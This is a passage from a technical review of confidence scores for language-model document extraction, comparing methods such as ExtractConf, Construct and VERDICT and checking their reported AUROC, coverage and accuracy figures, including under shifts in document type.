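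A second model can catch some of the errors that one model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure excludes questions where Llama made that error only some of the time. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated, even across companies. Agreement between two strong models is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but not independent confirmation.

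### Adding evidence from the page

Jin and colleagues built a score from 34 measurements of each extraction. They first searched the text from the character-recognition software for the extracted value. If the value does not appear there, it is probably wrong. If it appears several times, the model may have picked the wrong occurrence.

Eleven measurements concern legibility, including the sharpness and contrast of the image around the value, the height of the letters, and how much the extracted value differs from the text the other software read there. Others include the value's length, its share of easily confused characters like 0 and O, and the model's stated confidence.

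Another 15 concern position. The system looks for the nearest word to the left of the value on the same line, or above it if there is none, and treats that word as the label. It then measures the distance from the label's centre to the value's centre in units of the label's height:

$$z=\frac{\text{centre of value}-\text{centre of label}}{\text{height of label}}$$

This makes positions comparable between pages of different sizes. The system also divides the page into a 32 × 32 grid, records which squares contain text, and finds the 50 most similar pages in a labelled archive. The positions of the same field on those pages give a probability distribution for where it should be. If the value appears at several places z_c on the page, forming a set C, the position score averages over all of them:

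$$s=\log\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}p(z_c\mid\text{similar pages})\right)$$

If the system used only a value's best location, a wrong value would look right whenever one copy of it happened to be where the field belongs. When the archive has no similar page, the system uses the field's usual position across all documents.

The last eight measurements are validity checks that test whether a date or currency code exists, whether net amount and tax add up to the total, and whether the second model returned the same value. The arithmetic and format rules contributed little, because most of the wrong values were well formed.

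A boosted-tree classifier combines the measurements. It builds 200 small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and outputs a probability that the extraction is correct. Position accounted for 49% of the influence on the scores and legibility for 39%.

On one broadcaster's order confirmation, Gemini gave the print date in the footer, 08/06/2020, as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995. Qwen gave the correct date, 07/21/2020. The classifier scored Qwen's date 0.943 and Gemini's only 0.083, because issue dates rarely appear in the footer. When the models disagree, the full system keeps the value with the higher score, so it would keep Qwen's date here.

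### Coverage compared with the ceiling

With the added evidence, the single models' AUROC rose to between 0.908 and 0.996. The table compares coverage at a 10% error target with the normal model's prediction and with the ceiling a/(1 − α), the largest share that a perfect ranker could accept.

| Collection | Model | AUROC | Stated confidence | Added evidence | Predicted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
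| DocILE | Qwen | 0.911 | 1.6% | 39.3% | 40% | 57.4% |
| DocILE | Gemini | 0.908 | 0.1% | 42.6% | 42% | 59.8% |
| FATURA | Qwen | 0.990 | 0.1% | 66.3% | 66% | 66.9% |
| FATURA | Gemini | 0.996 | 7.0% | 70.5% | 71% | 71.0% |
| VRDU | Qwen | 0.921 | 2.9% | 60.5% | 59% | 70.3% |
| VRDU | Gemini | 0.934 | 0.1% | 66.9% | 62% | 70.8% |

The predictions are now within five points of the measured coverage in every case. They also help explain why coverage is lowest on DocILE. Qwen's predicted coverage is 19 points lower on DocILE than on VRDU, and about 17 of those points come from lower accuracy rather than weaker ranking.

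On DocILE, more than 40% of the extractions would have to go to review even with a perfect confidence score. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, recommends checking this limit on automatic acceptance before working on confidence scores.

Using both models and keeping the higher-scoring value raised coverage to 49.4% on DocILE, 72.3% on FATURA and 70.8% on VRDU. On VRDU, the gain came from a lower base error rate rather than better ranking, since the combined AUROC of 0.928 is lower than Gemini's 0.934. At the 20% target, the combined system accepted 83.8% of the VRDU extractions. If it met the target, at least 67% of all its extractions were correct, compared with 63.7% for Gemini alone.

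The ceiling also gives reason to doubt the safety margin. For Gemini on VRDU, coverage at the 20% target was 79.7%, just above the ceiling of 79.6%. Even if the filter accepted every correct extraction, slightly more than 20% of the accepted ones would be wrong. On FATURA, Gemini's error rate was at least 19.6% by the same calculation. A gate with 95% confidence would have required about 18% or less, even with all 1,767 extractions labelled.

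The coverages come from test documents and the accuracies from all documents, so an easier test sample could account for part of this. Jin and colleagues report that errors stayed at or below the target, but they do not state the confidence level of their guarantee. The coverages are best read as how much extracted data can be accepted using the scores when the error rate just meets the target. A company that wanted a guarantee would have to accept somewhat less of the data.

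### Familiar layouts and labelled history

The near-perfect results on FATURA are due in large part to how its invoices were made. Limam and colleagues generated all 10,000 from 50 templates, and every invoice from a template has its fields in the same places. OCBC split the data by document to train and test its classifier, but with 200 invoices and at most 50 templates, the same templates almost certainly appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier could then learn which fields a model gets wrong on each template.

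Systems that depend on position do much worse on new templates. When Limam and colleagues trained a system to find and label the fields on FATURA invoices, its F1 was 0.88 on new invoices from familiar templates and 0.56 on templates it had never seen. That system had to extract the fields, not just score them, so OCBC's score might degrade less on new templates.

DocILE is a better guide to real use. The OCBC tests used its 500 validation documents, with its training data as the archive. Šimsa and colleagues chose the validation documents so that a quarter have layouts absent from the training data and another quarter have layouts with at most three training examples. Jin and colleagues sorted the documents by familiarity but published only overall results, so coverage on new layouts could be well below 49%.

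They argue that this matters little to a bank, because most of its documents use known templates and unfamiliar ones would go to review. The claim about review depends on the classifier giving low scores to errors on new layouts, which the missing breakdown would have tested.

The method also needs labelled data from past documents. The archives held 417 to 5,180 labelled documents, and each classifier trained on roughly 800 to 2,600 labelled extractions. Stated confidence used no such training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the page evidence. Some types of field may be wrong more often, and a classifier could learn this from a value's length and share of digits, which can reveal whether it is an address or an amount. A classifier given only the type of field and the stated confidence would have been a useful baseline.

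The paper calls its score calibrated but reports no ECE, Brier score or calibration curve for any method. The score's higher coverage does not depend on calibration, since recalibrating Gemini's stated confidence with an increasing mapping would have left its coverage on VRDU at 0.2%.

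## Scoring extracted fields with evidence from outside the model

Like OCBC's system, Kumar's ExtractConf, which is designed for invoices, uses a classifier to combine evidence from the page with signals from the model. On 267 fields from DocILE, self-consistency was much better calibrated than ExtractConf, with an ECE of 0.075 compared with 0.199, but its AURC was far worse, at 0.138 compared with 0.043. Isotonic regression cut ExtractConf's ECE to 0.034 and left its AURC almost unchanged, at 0.044.

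ExtractConf ranks fields better than self-consistency does. However, Kumar's main result of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage is impossible on this test set, and the AURC of 0.043 is too low to be consistent with the reported AUROC.

### Reading each invoice twice

Kumar, who works for the financial-software company Perfios, has GPT-4o read each document with two prompts. Under the Hunter prompt, GPT-4o has to give a value for a named field, so it tends to invent values for fields that the invoice lacks. Under the Mapper prompt, it lists the most prominent values on the page, so it tends to miss inconspicuous fields. If the two readings give different totals, at least one is wrong. If only Hunter returns a due date, the invoice may not have one. Kumar argues that repeating either prompt would not expose these weaknesses.

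Amazon's text-recognition software reads the page separately. ExtractConf checks whether the extracted value appears in that text and how closely it matches. GPT-4o also lists the words near each value, and the system draws a box around those words on the page. It measures the sharpness of the image inside each box and the distance between the Hunter and Mapper boxes. If the Hunter and Mapper readings return the same amount from opposite corners of the page, they may agree by coincidence. This evidence is not fully independent of the model, because the boxes depend on the words GPT-4o lists.

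Other measurements describe the type of field and the token probabilities, including their lowest value and spread. A boosted-tree classifier trained on 1,072 labelled fields combines all 40 measurements into one score.

### How much the page evidence adds

Kumar also trained classifiers on one kind of evidence at a time. All the classifiers in the table know the type of field.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
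|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| Self-consistency, five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Classifier, position only | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Classifier, agreement between readings only | 0.828 | 0.207 | 0.102 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.076 |
| Classifier, text recognition only | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.079 |
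| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 | 0.065 |
| ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.043 |
| ExtractConf with isotonic regression | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.044 |

Almost four fifths of the improvement in AUROC came from using the token probabilities better, with the help of labelled data but no evidence from the page. The average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.705. A classifier given only token statistics and the type of field reached 0.880, and adding all the other evidence raised this to 0.928. OCBC's gains may also have come mostly from better use of token probabilities.

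The text-recognition classifier has a higher AUROC than the token-probability classifier, which Kumar cites to argue that extraction errors are "document-caused, not model-caused". But the difference is only 0.016, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 even if errors are independent, because the test set has about 71 wrong fields. By AURC, the token-probability classifier is slightly better.

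The two most influential measurements don't settle the matter either. Kumar describes them as signs of readability, but the paper's list of measurements defines them as the share of nearby recognized text that closely matches the extracted value. They show whether GPT-4o and the text-recognition software read the same thing, which is useful but different from image quality. OCBC's tests on DocILE also give reason for doubt, since the recognition software had found at least 70% of the wrong values on the page.

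Kumar also criticizes the three simple scores because they accept nearly every field at a threshold of 0.5. Their low AUROCs are better evidence against them, because accepting too many fields is a problem of scale, which a higher threshold can fix if the score has enough distinct values.

### The claim of 99.1% accuracy

Kumar reports that sending the lowest-scored 20% of fields to review raises accuracy from 73.3% across all fields to 99.1% among the rest. Even a perfect ranker could reach only a/c, the accuracy before filtering divided by the share of fields accepted, which is 0.733/0.80, or about 92%. In a test set of 267 fields, about 196 are correct. Accepting 80% of them means accepting about 214, so at least 18 accepted fields must be wrong, whereas 99.1% accuracy would allow only two.

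The 73.3% doesn't match any whole number of correct fields out of 267, since 195 would give 73.0% and 196 would give 73.4%. The accuracy curve may therefore come from a different set of fields. The claim would still be wrong, because the ceiling depends only on the starting accuracy and the coverage.

The paper's abstract attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band" without giving its coverage, and that version could be true. Getting 99.1% on the 267 test fields requires accepting 106 to 117 of them with exactly one error. Two errors would require at least 209 correct fields, and the test set has fewer correct fields than that. Coverage would then be 40–44%, and a company would have to review more than half of its fields instead of a fifth.

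At 80% coverage, the model of normally distributed scores predicts about 88% accuracy for an AUROC of 0.928. This is much better than 73%, but about one accepted field in eight would still be wrong.

The AURC has a similar problem. The same ceiling gives the lowest possible AURC:

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\min}=\int_a^1\left(1-\frac{a}{c}\right)dc=(1-a)+a\ln a$$

With a = 0.734, this is 0.039. The reported AURC of 0.043 would make ExtractConf's ranking almost perfect, but its AUROC of 0.928 means that a wrong field outranks a correct one in 7.2% of pairs. These mistakes raise AURC least when they occur at the bottom of the ranking, with about 14 correct fields below all 71 wrong ones. Even then, AURC would be about 0.056, which is higher than the reported value.

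In the worst case, about five wrong fields rank above everything else, and AURC is about 0.13. ExtractConf therefore beats self-consistency's 0.138 whichever fields it misranks, if its AUROC is right. But Kumar's claim that ExtractConf reduces AURC by 70% compared with the average log-probability is too high, because an AURC of 0.056 would be a reduction of only 61%. The discrepancy could arise if Kumar calculated the area in an unusual way or used different fields for the two measures.

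### Checking the values with another model

ExtractConf needs token probabilities and labelled fields, and a company may have neither. In *Confidence Scores*, the extraction company Extend recommends text-recognition confidence and a review agent instead of its token-probability score, which it is phasing out. Goh and Mueller's method, Construct, needs only the document, the instructions, the list of fields and the extracted values. It sends them to a judge model, which the paper calls the verifier.

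The verifier receives five prompts at once:

- One asks for an argument that the output is wrong and then for a score from 0 to 100 for the whole document.
- Another asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each field.
- A third asks for a verbal rating of each field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
- The remaining two ask for a list of suspicious fields and a score for the whole document. One tells the verifier to be extremely strict, and the other asks it to assess the evidence for every field.

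Construct converts the verbal ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A field on a list of suspicious fields gets 0.1 from that prompt, and any other field gets 0.9. The score for field i is the average of the four results:

$$S_i=\tfrac14\,(n_i+v_i+f_i+g_i),\qquad f_i,g_i\in\{0.1,\,0.9\}$$

Here n is the numerical score, v is the converted verbal rating, and f and g come from the two lists. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini extracted "us" as a location from a sentence about a company selling "its stake in us". Construct scored this extraction 0.1875, which would result from a numerical score of 0.30, a rating of "Uncertain" and a place on both lists.

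The formula limits scores to between 0.05 and 0.95, so if all five calls return in time, it cannot produce the scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03 that Goh and Mueller print for the Brightstone invoice. Those scores may come from an earlier version, since Goh and Mueller had already published the same ones for a commercial product in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (2025).

The upper limit also creates ties. In the paper's examples of detected errors, all ten correct fields with published scores are at exactly 0.95. Ties could limit the choice of thresholds, as they did for Gemma's judge score, but Goh and Mueller do not report how many fields tie or what coverage is possible at a given target.

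Construct scores a whole document by taking the harmonic mean of the field scores from each of the two field-by-field prompts, then averaging the two results with the other three document scores. The harmonic mean gives low scores more weight. For four fields, three at 0.95 and one at 0.05, it is 0.17, while an ordinary average would be 0.73. The effect weakens as forms get longer. With 55 fields at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.72, so a long form with one obvious error can still get a fairly high score.

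### Results on four datasets

Goh and Mueller used GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and tested it on the output of five models: GPT-4.1-mini itself, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not provide token probabilities at the time.

In the financial dataset, the model extracts companies, dates, amounts and similar items from business news and filings. In another, it extracts personal information from short texts. The third contains invented insurance claims, and the fourth contains small data tables that the model has to describe. The document counts below come from Cleanlab, the company where Goh and Mueller developed the method. The last column shows the ceiling a/(1 − α) for whole documents.

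| Dataset | Documents | Fields correct, GPT-5 | Documents fully correct, GPT-5 | Most documents acceptable at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | about 2,120 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 74% |
| Personal information | 100 | 97.9% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Insurance claims | 30 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 32% |
| Data tables | 100 | 95.6% | 76.0% | 80% |

Goh and Mueller chart the AUROCs and describe their ranking in the text. For whole documents, Construct had the highest AUROC on all four datasets and for all five models. A single judge call did moderately well, and the average token log-probability varied widely between models. For individual fields, Construct also beat both versions of the judge, including the more expensive one that makes a separate call for each field.

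The comparison with the judge is not entirely fair. Goh and Mueller took the judge's prompt from earlier work on rating chatbots, so it covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. Construct's prompts cover only whether the values are correct and complete, and include an instruction to penalize small mistakes. Some of Construct's advantage may therefore come from better wording. Running the judge five times with one of Construct's prompts would have given a stronger baseline.

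Goh and Mueller tested what each of the five prompts contributes. Removing one lowered the average AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7% of its value, and adding more prompts improved it by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the prompts complement each other, though it doesn't show how much an ordinary judge would gain from repetition.

The insurance results are especially uncertain. The 30 claims have four top-level fields each, or only 120 in total, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in accuracy by a single field. GPT-5 got only nine documents fully correct, so a whole-document AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.10. The financial dataset gives much stronger evidence because it contains more than 600 documents with a GPT-5 error.

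The high field accuracy for personal information can also be misleading, because most of the dataset's 56 possible fields are empty in any one text. A payment receipt in the paper fills only four. GPT-5 got about 1.2 fields wrong per text, which is a small share of 56 but could be a large share of the values that would enter a database.

Empty fields can inflate AUROC too. Suppose GPT-5 filled four fields in every text and made all its errors in those fields. A score that recorded only whether a field was empty would have an AUROC of 0.97, even though it would give every filled field the same score. A company that wants to filter extracted values would learn more from AUROC on the filled fields alone.

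Goh and Mueller also take the lowest-scored outputs, as many as there are errors in total, and measure what share of them are wrong. Construct again came first in every comparison. This measure is more relevant to filtering because it gives one point on the risk–coverage curve. If 5% of fields are wrong and 60% of the lowest-scored 5% are errors, sending those fields to review leaves an error rate of 2.1% among the rest.

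The paper's introduction describes teams that review 1–5% of cases and reliably automate the rest. The benchmark does not support this for whole documents. The highest document accuracy in any test was 77%, for Gemini 3 Pro on data tables. If a company reviewed 5% of those documents, at least 19% of the accepted ones would contain an error, even if the confidence scores ranked them perfectly. For individual fields, the claim could hold on three datasets, but not on the insurance claims.

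### Faults in the reference labels

Goh and Mueller built their own benchmark because every public one they examined contained many wrong or inconsistent labels. In a set of financial texts, annotators had labelled "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence but not in a similar one. In a set of personal information, an examination date, 18/01/1960, was labelled as a date of birth. In a set of lease contracts, the end date of one lease was given as "five years", so a model that extracted the right date would be marked wrong.

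To clean the financial data, Goh and Mueller removed five ambiguous categories and merged two overlapping ones for places. They also corrected labels in the personal-information data and wrote the insurance claims and tables themselves. Goh and Mueller (2025) add in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* that they used leading language models and Cleanlab's own software to look for errors. This was a practical way to find bad labels, but it may favour Construct. If the models mainly flagged labels that differed from their own answers, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones a model would also accept.

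The new labels still have gaps. Langfuse's *Evaluate and Improve Structured Extraction*, a tutorial that uses the insurance data, notes that 11 of the 27 insured objects have no identifier in the reference, although the list of fields requires one. Langfuse leaves the missing identifiers out of its accuracy calculation. If Goh and Mueller counted them, any model that had to supply an identifier would be marked wrong on those 11. That might help explain why all five models scored between 75.0% and 77.5% on the insurance fields, but the same parts of the claims may also be difficult for every model.

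It could also make Construct look better at finding errors. In one published example, GPT-4.1-mini returned an insured object with the identifier OBJ-000001 that the claim did not mention, and the verifier flagged it. Fabricated values like this are easier to detect than a plausible date taken from the wrong part of a document.

Cleanlab, which Mueller co-founded, had a commercial interest in the results. It sold trust scores to companies, and it advertised "25% greater precision/recall" in a December 2025 post about the benchmark without giving a threshold. In January, two months before the paper appeared, Northcutt (2026) announced in *Letter from the CEO* that Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies data for training AI, had acquired Cleanlab and its evaluation technology. Goh and Mueller have published the code and datasets, so other researchers can rerun the comparison with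 a better judge and measure coverage at fixed error targets.

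## Confidence scores when the type of document changes

A confidence score fitted to one type of document, such as invoices, can work poorly on another. In *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), the score for extracted values had an AUROC of 0.940 on documents like those in the training data. On a standard Australian shareholding form, AUROC fell to 0.611, although the extractor made fewer mistakes on that form.

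### Scoring each value and its location

In VERDICT, from the AI company Quantiphi, Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, then receives the page and the extracted values and writes the coordinates of a box around each value, so that a reviewer can see where it came from. A small neural network uses signals from this step to compute two scores for each field, one for the value and one for the location.

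A value counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly, apart from capitalization and whitespace. A location counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the reference box is at least 40% of the area they cover together.

Harikrishnan and colleagues compared four sets of signals:

- **Token probabilities:** the average, minimum, spread and number of Qwen's log-probabilities for the coordinates, plus flags for a missing value or box.
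- **Token probabilities and a text check:** the check measures how closely the words inside the box match the value, and counts how often the value appears in the document.
- **Token probabilities and hidden states:** the hidden states come from a middle and a late layer of Qwen, together with visual features of the area inside the box.
- **All signals** together.

The training documents came from two collections, DocILE (by Šimsa and colleagues) and *KVP10k* (2024). DocILE has a fixed list of 33 fields here. *KVP10k* contains pages from public files and the web, and its field names are the labels that appear on each page. Harikrishnan and colleagues ran every test with Qwen as released and again after fine-tuning it on 10,500 other documents from these collections to locate values.

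| Data | Documents | Fields | Values correct | Locations correct, Qwen as released | Locations correct, Qwen fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the scores | 8,840 | 75,469 | 59.3% | 43.2% | 84.8% |
| Familiar test documents | 1,883 | 15,291 | 60.0% | 42.1% | 85.2% |
| Form-NLU | 535 | 6,229 | 77.2% | 1.9% | 58.6% |
| VRDU registration forms | 200 | 501 | 86.4% | 42.1% | 69.9% |

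The two unfamiliar collections are narrow. *Form-NLU* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses a single form, on which large shareholders report changes in their holdings. The 535 documents in the test match the number in Form-NLU's training split, which has only digitally completed forms, so the test probably leaves out the scanned and handwritten ones. The VRDU documents (Wang and colleagues) are foreign agents' registrations with the US government, taken from three templates.

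### What hidden states add on familiar documents

With Qwen as released, adding hidden states to the token probabilities raised AUROC for values from 0.730 to 0.914 on the familiar documents. Calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.008 to 0.049, but the ranking became far more useful. Under the model of normally distributed scores, coverage at a 10% error target would rise from about 7% to 53%.

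The comparison may understate what token probabilities can do. The value score used the probabilities of Qwen's coordinates, because Harikrishnan and colleagues had not stored the probabilities of the values that Gemini wrote. In Kumar's invoice test, a classifier that used the extractor's own token probabilities and the field type reached 0.880.

Qwen's hidden states contain information about whether a value is correct even when Qwen puts the box in the wrong place. Among the 8,854 familiar fields that Qwen mislocated before fine-tuning, the value score had an AUROC of 0.918. Qwen receives both the page and the claimed value as input, so its hidden states can reflect whether the value matches the page.

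Some of the errors on familiar documents may also be easy to predict. In one currency column, Gemini rewrote the printed value in 688 of 1,263 fields, so text recognition could not find its version on the page. If the reference kept the printed symbol, exact matching would count all 688 as wrong, about 11% of all errors in the test. A score could be trained to recognize this pattern, but that would not help on a form without a currency field.

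### Results on unfamiliar forms

The table shows AUROC before and after adding hidden states to the token probabilities.

| Score | Familiar documents | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, Qwen as released | 0.730 → 0.914 | 0.451 → 0.543 | 0.690 → 0.795 |
| Value, Qwen fine-tuned | 0.793 → 0.924 | 0.531 → 0.591 | 0.699 → 0.814 |
| Location, Qwen as released | 0.681 → 0.906 | 0.618 → 0.925 | 0.545 → 0.772 |
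| Location, Qwen fine-tuned | 0.759 → 0.861 | 0.644 → 0.598 | 0.714 → 0.697 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that the advantage of hidden states "does not survive a distribution shift" holds for locations after fine-tuning, where hidden states made the ranking worse on both collections. For values, however, between 45% and 87% of the gain remained, but the ranking of values on Form-NLU was close to chance.

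The design of the form may be partly responsible. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that AUROC for values was 0.050 to 0.133 lower for fields that share a type with another field, such as two dates, because a plausible value may belong to the other field. In Form-NLU, this applies to every field except the class of securities. The other eleven fields are two names, two identifiers, three dates, two share counts and two voting percentages.

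The next table gives the results at a fixed threshold of 0.80 with all signals. Each cell shows the share of accepted items that were correct, followed by coverage.

| Score | Familiar documents | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, Qwen as released | 90.8% at 48% | 85.5% at 14% | 99.1% at 16% |
| Value, Qwen fine-tuned | 92.7% at 52% | 83.5% at 45% | 97.0% at 23% |
| Location, Qwen as released | 88.0% at 29% | 69.0% at under 0.5% | 78.8% at 8% |
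| Location, Qwen fine-tuned | 94.1% at 77% | 67.8% at 63% | 77.5% at 31% |

Harikrishnan and colleagues overstate how well the fine-tuned model handles locations on unfamiliar forms when they call its trade-offs usable on all three sets of documents. About a third of the boxes accepted on Form-NLU were wrong. On VRDU, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered the accuracy of accepted locations from 84.2% to 74.5%. By subtraction, locations that scored between 0.50 and 0.90 were right about 90% of the time, more often than those that scored above 0.90.

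### Base error rate, ranking and threshold

A change in document type can affect the base error rate, the ranking and the meaning of a fixed threshold. We can separate these effects for values using the published figures. If only the base error rate changed, the shares of correct and wrong values that pass the threshold (T and F) would stay the same. AUROC would too, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes. A large change in AUROC therefore means that something other than the base error rate has changed.

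The table applies this to the value score, using fine-tuned Qwen, all signals and a threshold of 0.80. The last two rows keep T and F at their values for familiar documents and change only the base error rate.

| | Familiar documents | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 60.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| Share of correct values accepted (T) | 80% | 49% | 26% |
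| Share of wrong values accepted (F) | 9% | 33% | 5% |
| Coverage | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Correct among those accepted | 92.7% | 83.5% | 97.0% |
| Coverage if only the base error rate had changed | – | 64% | 71% |
| Correct among those accepted in that case | – | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Both unfamiliar collections had a lower base error rate, which should have made filtering easier. On Form-NLU, however, the scores ranked values less well, so fewer correct values and more wrong ones passed, which more than cancelled this benefit. Moving the threshold would not help much. Accuracy among accepted values stayed between 81.7% and 83.5% at the four thresholds Harikrishnan and colleagues report, from 0.50 to 0.90.

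The main problem on VRDU was that the threshold was too high. Much smaller shares of both correct and wrong values passed, which means that scores were generally lower. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raised coverage from 23% to 49%, and 95.4% of the accepted values were still correct. With a 10% error target, a company could accept about 70% of the values, even if it chose the additional ones at random from those below 0.50.

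The base error rate can also change what a score means without any change in ranking. If a is the old accuracy and a′ the new one, a calibrated score s should become s′, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

Going from 60% accuracy to VRDU's 86.4% multiplies the odds of a correct extraction by 4.3, so a score of 0.80 would correspond to about a 94% probability of being correct. A company that kept its threshold at 0.80 would be stricter than it intended.

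Changing the extractor but keeping the familiar documents isolates the effect of the base error rate. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.6%, while AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.956. A threshold of 0.90 accepted about the same shares of correct values (74% for Haiku and 71% for Gemini) and wrong values (6% for both). But coverage fell from 45% to 35%, and accuracy among accepted values fell from 94.5% to 90.4%.

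The confidence score that ranks extractions best can change with the type of document. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained a small Qwen model to extract names of people, organizations and places from US company filings, then tested it on financial news and tweets.

| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
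| Average token probability, extracted name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

A company that chose a score by its AUROC on filings would pick the one that works worst of the three on news and tweets. The model writes the formatting in its output with high probability on any kind of text, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this hides the model's uncertainty about the names.

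In other studies, the ranking of answers stayed more reliable than the scores' numerical values. Xi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trivia questions could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its scores were no longer usable as probabilities. In the question-answering test by Alves and Vermeersch, the threshold also transferred less well than the ranking. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that the ECE of Jev, the commercial typed-decision model, was 0.020 on requests to a voice assistant in Portuguese and 0.171 on financial tweets.

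### An AUROC of 0.980 with almost nothing accepted

In the VERDICT study, the location score that looked best was the least useful. On Form-NLU, using Qwen as released and all signals, it had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. But a threshold of 0.50 accepted only about 1% of the locations, and a third of those were wrong.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen located only 117 of the 6,229 fields correctly, or 1.9%. With 6,112 wrong locations, an AUROC of 0.980 means that a correct location scores below about 122 wrong ones on average, which is more than the total number of correct locations.

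The low ECE is just as uninformative. Nearly every location was wrong, so scoring all of them 0 would have given an ECE of only 0.019.

No confidence score could have made this output useful. To meet a 10% error target, correct locations must be accepted at about 470 times the rate of wrong ones, and even a perfect ranking would allow only 2.1% of the locations to be accepted. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that the probabilistic meaning of AUROC does not depend on how common each class is. For the same reason, AUROC cannot be used to tell that so few locations are acceptable.

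The high AUROC was also easy to achieve. Token probabilities and the text check gave 0.974 without hidden states. When a box is in the wrong part of the page, the words inside it usually don't match the extracted value.

Fine-tuning worsened both measures, with an AUROC of 0.636 and an ECE of 0.210. But at a threshold of 0.50, the number of correct locations accepted rose from about 40 to about 3,300. About 1,500 wrong ones were also accepted, so a person would still have to check the locations.

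Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit on tweets, where about 95% of sentences contained at least one extraction error. Even a perfect ranker could accept fewer than 6% of the sentences without exceeding a 10% error target. On the filings, where 34.3% of sentences contained an error, accepting only the highest-scoring 40% reduced the error rate to below 2%.

### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

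Harikrishnan and colleagues argue that on new documents, the information in the hidden states about whether a location is correct is "displaced, not destroyed". To test this, they fitted linear classifiers to predict correctness from the hidden states. A classifier's weights define a direction in the hidden states along which correct and wrong locations separate. If that direction changes with the documents, a classifier fitted on the old ones will fail even though the information is still there.

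The table shows AUROC on Form-NLU after fine-tuning. The classifiers in the last column were trained on four fifths of the Form-NLU data and tested on the remaining fifth.

| Signals | Fitted on familiar documents | Fitted on Form-NLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.493 | 0.911 |
| Hidden states, late layer | 0.544 | 0.892 |
| Visual features inside the box | 0.395 | 0.872 |
| Text check | 0.797 | 0.799 |

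The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was −0.06 for the middle layer and 0.90 for the text check. A similarity of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and unrelated fits typically fall between about −0.1 and 0.1. Before fine-tuning, the middle-layer classifier fitted on familiar documents still had an AUROC of 0.846 on Form-NLU. Fine-tuning therefore made Qwen much better at locating values but made the score harder to transfer.

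These results show that hidden states contain information about correctness on Form-NLU, but it may differ from the information that worked on the familiar documents. Every document in Form-NLU follows one template. If Qwen usually puts the box for one of the dates in the wrong place, a classifier fitted on these forms could learn to recognize that field and give it a low score. It would then rank locations well without detecting any general sign of error. Fitting a classifier on one unfamiliar form and testing it on another would help show whether it detects errors in general or only recognizes particular fields. Harikrishnan and colleagues note that they have not shown that the change of direction causes the loss of ranking.

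Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a similar pattern in question answering and summarization. Linear classifiers worked well on the kind of data they were trained on but often failed on other kinds. On a ranking scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, a classifier on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.63 for short answers when trained on the same kind of data, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability of the model's output, which needs no training, scored 0.57.

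Comparing the value with the text on the page carries over better to new types of document, because a match means much the same on any form. With fine-tuned Qwen, using only token probabilities and the text check gave location AUROCs of 0.778 on Form-NLU and 0.765 on VRDU, compared with 0.636 and 0.739 using all signals. On Form-NLU, a system without Qwen did better still. It found each value by text search and scored it from nine simple measurements, such as the number of matches. At a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 87% of the values, of which 84.6% were correct, compared with 74% and 81.7% for the full system.

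In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) also found that checking evidence helps on unfamiliar data. They trained one model to judge only whether an answer about an image was correct, and another to also judge whether the answering model had looked at the right part of the image. On a set of deliberately difficult questions answered by OpenAI's o3, the additional judgements raised coverage from 3.8% to 8.2% at a 10% error rate. Coverage more than doubled, but over 90% of the answers would still go to review.

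### Adapting to new documents

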